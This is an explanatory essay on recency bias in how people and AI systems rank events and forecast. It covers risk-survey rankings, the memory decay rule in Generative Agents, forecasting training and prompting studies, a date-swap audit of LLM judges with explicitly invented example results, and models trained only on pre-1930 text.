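Applying the rule for floods to pandemics shows roughly what steady learning would look like. If only the 1918 influenza and COVID-19 count as pandemics of that scale, someone in 2019 could look back on one in 102 years, or about 1% a year. The estimate would rise to two in 103 years, or 1.9%, in 2020, and would still be 1.8% in 2026. On this reasoning, concern about the next ten years should have stayed well above its pre-pandemic level, unless the world had become much better prepared.

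The rankings can't show conclusively whether nearness in time distorts priorities. The 2021 survey scored impact from 1 to 5, while the 2026 survey scored severity from 1 to 7, and the list of risks changed in between. A risk can also drop in a ranking because others have become more worrying. Some movement is probably noise. Crime and illicit economic activity rose 16 places in the ten-year ranking in the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2025* (2025), then fell 14 places a year later, and the ten-year outlook for crime is very unlikely to have changed that much both times.

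Respondents' short-term and long-term rankings differ, which is the best evidence that they don't simply project the headlines forward. *These are the top 10 risks in 2026* (Elsner, 2026) reports that geoeconomic confrontation (states using tariffs, sanctions and similar measures against each other) ranked first over two years but 19th over ten, while harm from AI ranked 30th over two years and fifth over ten. A two-year outlook should follow current conditions closely, so respondents may have had good reason to move geoeconomic confrontation up eight places after a year of trade disputes.

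Using the two-year ranking to decide what to work on is dangerous, because a problem that will arrive in ten years and takes eight years to prepare for is urgent now, even if it ranks 30th. In 2026, environmental risks took the top three places in the ten-year ranking, but two of those three had dropped to 24th and 26th in the two-year ranking. The survey can't show whether governments or companies changed their spending as a result.

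### A memory that fades by the hour

Software can have a preference for recent events because a programmer wrote it in. Joon Sung Park and colleagues described an influential example in *Generative Agents* (2023), in which language models controlled 25 characters in a simulated town. Each character kept a growing record of what it had seen and done. The record was too long for the model to read at every step, so a program scored each memory and passed on the highest-scoring ones:

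score = recency + importance + relevance

The model rated each memory's importance from 1 (such as brushing one's teeth) to 10 (such as a break-up). The program measured relevance by how similar in meaning the memory was to the current situation. Recency started at 1 and was multiplied by 0.995 for every hour in the game since the character last retrieved the memory. Some programs built on the same idea use 0.99, which makes recency fade about twice as fast.

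| Time since last retrieval | Left at 0.995 an hour | Left at 0.99 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 89% | 79% |
| One week | 43% | 18% |
| 30 days | 2.7% | 0.07% |

With an hourly decay factor of 0.995, recency halves about every six days. The program then rescales recency, importance and relevance to run from 0 to 1 and adds them with equal weight. Suppose a character's memories range from this minute to many months ago, and their importance covers the whole scale from 1 to 10. A day-old memory then scores about 0.86 higher on recency than a month-old one. If both are equally relevant, yesterday's memory with an importance of 2 would outrank last month's with an importance of 9, because the difference in importance adds only 0.78.

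Two features reduce this bias toward recent memories. The program measures a memory's age from the last time a character retrieved it, so an old memory that keeps proving useful still counts as recent. The characters also write general conclusions from their memories, and the program stores these as new memories. Neither feature helps with an important event that no character has had reason to recall for a month.

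The arithmetic shows what the rule does, but it doesn't show that the rule causes harm. Park and colleagues wanted believable characters, and people do forget. They didn't test whether the characters neglected serious matters. The same rule would be a poor choice for an assistant that decides which unpaid bill or safety complaint to raise first. Other memory systems keep a fact until a newer one contradicts it, which suits addresses and job titles, but they would still need another way to decide which of two true facts is more urgent.

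### Choosing between incidents

Models favoured newer date labels in tests that used search passages, factual answers and short stories. A model sorting incident reports or patients would plausibly do the same, but this has not been measured.

Recency bias in what gets dealt with first would also be harder to test, because the time of an event is often good evidence of its urgency. Chest pain that began an hour ago needs attention sooner than chest pain that a doctor explained last month. But in a queue of complaints, the oldest may deserve priority because that person has waited longest. A fair test would keep the time of the event fixed, change only something irrelevant, such as the date on which a clerk copied the report into the system, and check whether the model moved the report up the queue.

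Evidence on AI search is also narrow, because the finding that answer engines cite fresher pages than Google comes from questions about cars. Newer pages are usually better for checking car prices and which models are on sale. They could mislead someone who asks which risks a city should prepare for, though this hasn't been shown, since the most informative flood may have happened 40 years ago.

A model could also inherit a distortion from its sources without itself preferring recent or nearby events. In Eisensee and Strömberg's data, American networks covered a third of earthquakes but only 3% of food shortages. An AI system that ranked disasters using those broadcasts alone would have missed the other 97% of food shortages, however fairly it weighed the disasters that were covered. Today's systems can search far more sources than four television networks, but this won't remove the gap if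 those sources concentrate on the same sudden and nearby events.

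## What reduces the distortion?

An hour of training makes people better forecasters. Swapping date labels shows whether a model's judgement depends on them. Prompts that tell a model how to reason help much less. Nobody seems to have tested whether any remedy improves how people or models rank historical events, so the evidence comes from forecasting and from experiments with dated text.

### An hour of training

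From 2011 to 2015, the US intelligence community sponsored forecasting tournaments with 100 to 150 questions a year, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, randomly assigned some forecasters to a course lasting no more than an hour and others to a control group. The course taught people to find a comparison class (also called a reference class), a group of similar past cases that supplies the base rate, and to adjust their forecasts only as much as the new evidence justifies.

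Trained forecasters had better Brier scores than the control group every year, by 10%, 12%, 6% and 7%. That is a good result for an hour of training, but the analysis left out anyone who attempted 30 questions or fewer. If the course discouraged weaker forecasters from answering more questions, it would seem more effective than it was.

Comparison classes may not explain the gain. In the first year, a third group learned to question their assumptions and imagine best and worst cases instead, and they improved by 11%. In the fourth year, trained forecasters marked which principles they had used, and forecasts that relied on comparison classes were more accurate than the rest. But people who think of comparison classes may just be better forecasters.

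The researchers did not measure recency bias, but their results suggest that following the news less is not the way to reduce overreaction. Trained forecasters revised their forecasts more often than the control group, making 4.3 forecasts per question in the third year compared with 1.9, and people who revised more tended to be more accurate.

### Scoring guesses about the past

Historians rarely get scores like these. Besides tournaments, Gill and colleagues suggest that historians publish predictions before visiting an archive, or end an article by stating what they expect sealed files to show. They also suggest checking guesses already in print. For example, one historian concluded that Britain's First World War debts to the United States were no longer an issue by 1940, but later archival work found that they caused diplomatic tension for decades.

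Historians could predict whether newly released files will show that a given event changed government policy, and scoring their predictions for events from different periods could reveal a recency bias. If they expected such changes too often for events of the 2000s but not for those of the 1950s, they would be overrating recent events. This proposal has no results yet, and it requires willing participants and newly released files. Britain's National Archives could supply some of the files, since it releases many government documents after twenty years.

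### Do better prompts help?

For a language model, the equivalent of training a person is adding an instruction to the prompt, which takes almost no effort. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 such instructions with a plain request for a probability, using four models from 2024 and 100 questions about events after the models' training cutoffs.

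| Instruction | Change in Brier score (negative is better) |
|---|---|
| Say how many of 100 similar cases would turn out this way | −0.014 |
| Start from how often similar events have happened | −0.011 |
| Reason by Bayes's rule | +0.030 |
| Propose several forecasts, evaluate them and select one | +0.033 |

Starting from the base rate improved the models' average scores, which were between 0.21 and 0.23, by about 5%. The gain was not statistically significant in the main analysis. It was significant in a simpler analysis, but that analysis did not account for the same questions and models recurring throughout the data.

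The Bayes prompt made forecasts worse, and the effect was statistically clear. Forecasts made with it averaged 20 percentage points from 50%, compared with 13 for the plain request, which makes each mistake larger. In a second experiment, Schoenegger and colleagues tried 18 longer prompts and added two early reasoning models. None of the prompts reliably improved forecasts, and one written by superforecasters made them worse.

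None of these models saw any news, so the experiments do not show whether stating a base rate first would keep a dramatic headline from distorting a forecast. That probably depends on which base rate the model states. In the S&P 500 example, the model needed the frequency of 0.8% gains over two days, but it could not have identified that as the relevant base rate before reading the news. A sensible procedure would therefore prompt the model for a base rate before it reads the news, and again afterwards for cases like the new situation.

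### Averaging forecasts made with and without news

Another cheap remedy is to have a model forecast once without news and once with it, and then average the two. Nobody seems to have published a direct test, but algebra shows when it can work. If *f* and *g* are the two forecasts, then

Brier score of the average = average of the two Brier scores − (*f* − *g*)² / 4

The average therefore never scores worse than the midpoint of the two scores. But it beats the better forecast only if the average squared gap between *f* and *g* over all questions is more than twice the difference between their Brier scores.

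For Lu and Zhang's small model, whose Brier score worsened from 0.159 to 0.250 when it read news, leaving out the news would almost certainly have been better than averaging the forecasts made with and without it. Averaging would have been better only if the two forecasts differed by at least about 43 percentage points on a typical question, and news raised the mean forecast by only 16. Averaging makes more sense when news helps about as often as it hurts. If both forecasts score equally well and typically differ by 20 points, averaging them improves the Brier score by 0.01.

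Correcting the model's average forecast would have helped it more. Its forecasts with news were 34 points too high on average, and subtracting that excess from every forecast lowers the Brier score by 0.34², or 0.116, to 0.134. That is still slightly worse than forecasting the 15% base rate every time. In practice, someone would have to estimate the excess from earlier questions, and the correction would be wrong if the new questions were of a different kind.

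### A date-swap audit on ten pairs

For a model that judges texts, the simplest remedy is to delete the dates, but the writing itself can still reveal a text's age. *Chronologic* trained a program to estimate a passage's date from its prose. When GPT-6 imitated a text from 1884, the program usually dated the result to within four years of the target.

Swapping the dates shows how much they matter. Suppose an auditor has ten pairs of texts and asks an LLM judge to choose the better one in each pair. The auditor first dates text A 2025 and text B 2005, then swaps the dates and asks again. These results are invented:

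| Pair | Choice when A is dated 2025 | Choice when A is dated 2005 | What the choice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | The text |
| 2 | B | B | The text |
| 3 | A | B | The newer date |
| 4 | A | B | The newer date |
| 5 | A | A | The text |
| 6 | B | A | The older date |
| 7 | A | B | The newer date |
| 8 | B | B | The text |
| 9 | A | B | The newer date |
| 10 | A | B | The newer date |

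The judge reversed six choices, five in one direction and one, pair 6, in the other. Arbitrary reversals cancel out, as in the tests with the 1950 label, so the best estimate of the bias is the difference, 5 − 1 = 4 pairs in ten, or 40 percentage points. The reversal in pair 6 suggests that about one of the other five was also due to chance.

The auditor can check this by rerunning the first version unchanged. If about two of the ten choices differ, random instability explains about two of the six reversals, as estimated.

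Ten pairs are too few to be sure that the bias is real. If dates had no effect, each of the six reversals would be equally likely to go either way, and at least five would favour the newer date with probability

(6 + 1) / 2⁶ = 7/64, or about 11%

With 100 pairs in the same proportions, the probability would be less than one in a million. The auditor should also present each pair in both orders, as Luo and colleagues did when an LLM judge compared their model's answers with another's. Each pair then takes four requests instead of one.

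The same procedure can also reduce the distortion. A program can accept only the verdicts that stay the same after the swap and treat the others as ties for a person to settle. In this example a person would have to settle six of the ten pairs, so deleting the dates would be a better first step.

### Models that know nothing after 1913 or 1930

Models trained only on old text have no hindsight about later events, except where later information leaks into the training data. Hiding a date from a modern model does not remove what it learned about later events. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth argue that no prompt can fully remove this hindsight, just as a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement cannot unlearn the war that followed.

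Developers had built many such models by late 2026, and this table lists some of the largest. The last column shows how often, in a test by Luo and colleagues, each model both dated and explained an event from before its cutoff.

| Model | Text | Parameters (billions) | Earlier events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | English, to 1930 | 13 | 34.5% |
| TypewriterLM | English, 1700–1913 | 7.2 | 6.2% |
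| Ranke-4B | Cutoffs from 1913 to 1946 | 4 | Not tested |
| GPT-1900 | English, to 1900 | 3.3 | 5.6% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | London, 1800–1875 | 1.2 | 0% |

Others cover different languages, such as the Polish models in *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), trained on text from before 1918, and the classical Chinese model in *Lüshi-1840* (2026). Finance researchers train a separate model for each recent year to keep lookahead bias out of forecast tests. Such models usually perform much worse than unrestricted ones, but Malamud, Kelly and colleagues (2026) substantially narrowed the gap in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* by training larger ones.

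Comparing language models with different training cutoffs could help to separate recency bias from significance. Göttlich and colleagues' Ranke-4B family, which includes models with 1913 and 1946 cutoffs, comes closest to what is needed. The Boer War had been over for 11 years in 1913 and the Crimean War for 57, compared with 44 and 90 years in 1946. If the weight writers gave an event were inversely proportional to the square root of the time since it ended, recency would multiply the Boer War's weight relative to the Crimean War's by about 2.3 in the 1913 model, but only by 1.4 in the 1946 model. Two world wars also changed how people saw both conflicts, so the test would need many pairs of events.

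The existing models are probably too weak to judge the importance of events, because they can't date or explain most of them. Later text can also leak into their training data. Luo and colleagues traced one model's answer about the Civil Rights Act of 1964 to a journal that a library had filed under the year it began. The sources are narrow as well, since almost 98% of TypewriterLM's text comes from books in Harvard's library.

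Talkie's answers describe a second world war as unlikely, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*. This shows what a model infers from the surviving text, not what people in 1930 believed. *Chronologic* found Talkie the best of seven open models at assigning high probability to authentic answers from the period. When models wrote their own answers to questions that depended on a historical point of view, Talkie scored 33 out of 100 and GPT-6 Astra scored 71. The researchers concluded that no model was yet a firm basis for research on how people in the past thought.

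Models trained on old text may be more useful now for correcting people's picture of the past. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had 240 people talk to either Talkie or GPT-5.5 and predict that model's moral verdicts. People tend to think past societies were more moral than today's, and this tendency weakened more among those who talked to Talkie. The models differ in much more than their cutoffs, so the cutoff may not be the cause.

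### Correcting too far

A system that ignores dates will apply repealed laws and repeat facts that are no longer true. The models tested on German law, for example, did best when a program filtered the statutes by date.

Dates also help a model understand a question. *Chronologic* shuffled the descriptions of context that accompany its questions, so that GPT-5.4 might see a question with the wrong date, country or type of author. The model's scores fell by 6 to 14 points. The experiment changed more than dates, but it shows that a model can do worse when a text's context is missing or wrong.

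People can also overcorrect. A forecaster who has learned to distrust headlines may stick to a 5% base rate after the news has raised the true chance to 50%. That error adds 0.20 to the expected Brier score, far more than the forecasting course reduced it.

Whether to hide a date therefore depends on whether it could change the right answer.

| Task | Most suitable remedy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
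| Judging the quality of stories or arguments | Hide the dates, and audit the judge by swapping them | The writing may reveal its age |
| Answering questions about laws, prices or office-holders | Keep the dates, and select documents valid at the time in question | The program must identify the right time |
| Forecasting by people | Brief training and regular scoring | Nobody knows which part of the training works |
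| Forecasting by models | Compare average forecasts with past outcomes and correct them | The correction may not suit new kinds of question |
| Ranking historical events | Rate a fixed list, and wait where delay does little harm | The list may reflect its compilers' biases |
| Learning how contemporaries judged events | Read their documents, with old-text models as a supplement | The models are weak, and archives are selective |

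Some tasks require including some dates but not others. A system that sorts incident reports should be given the date of each incident, but not the date a clerk filed the report.
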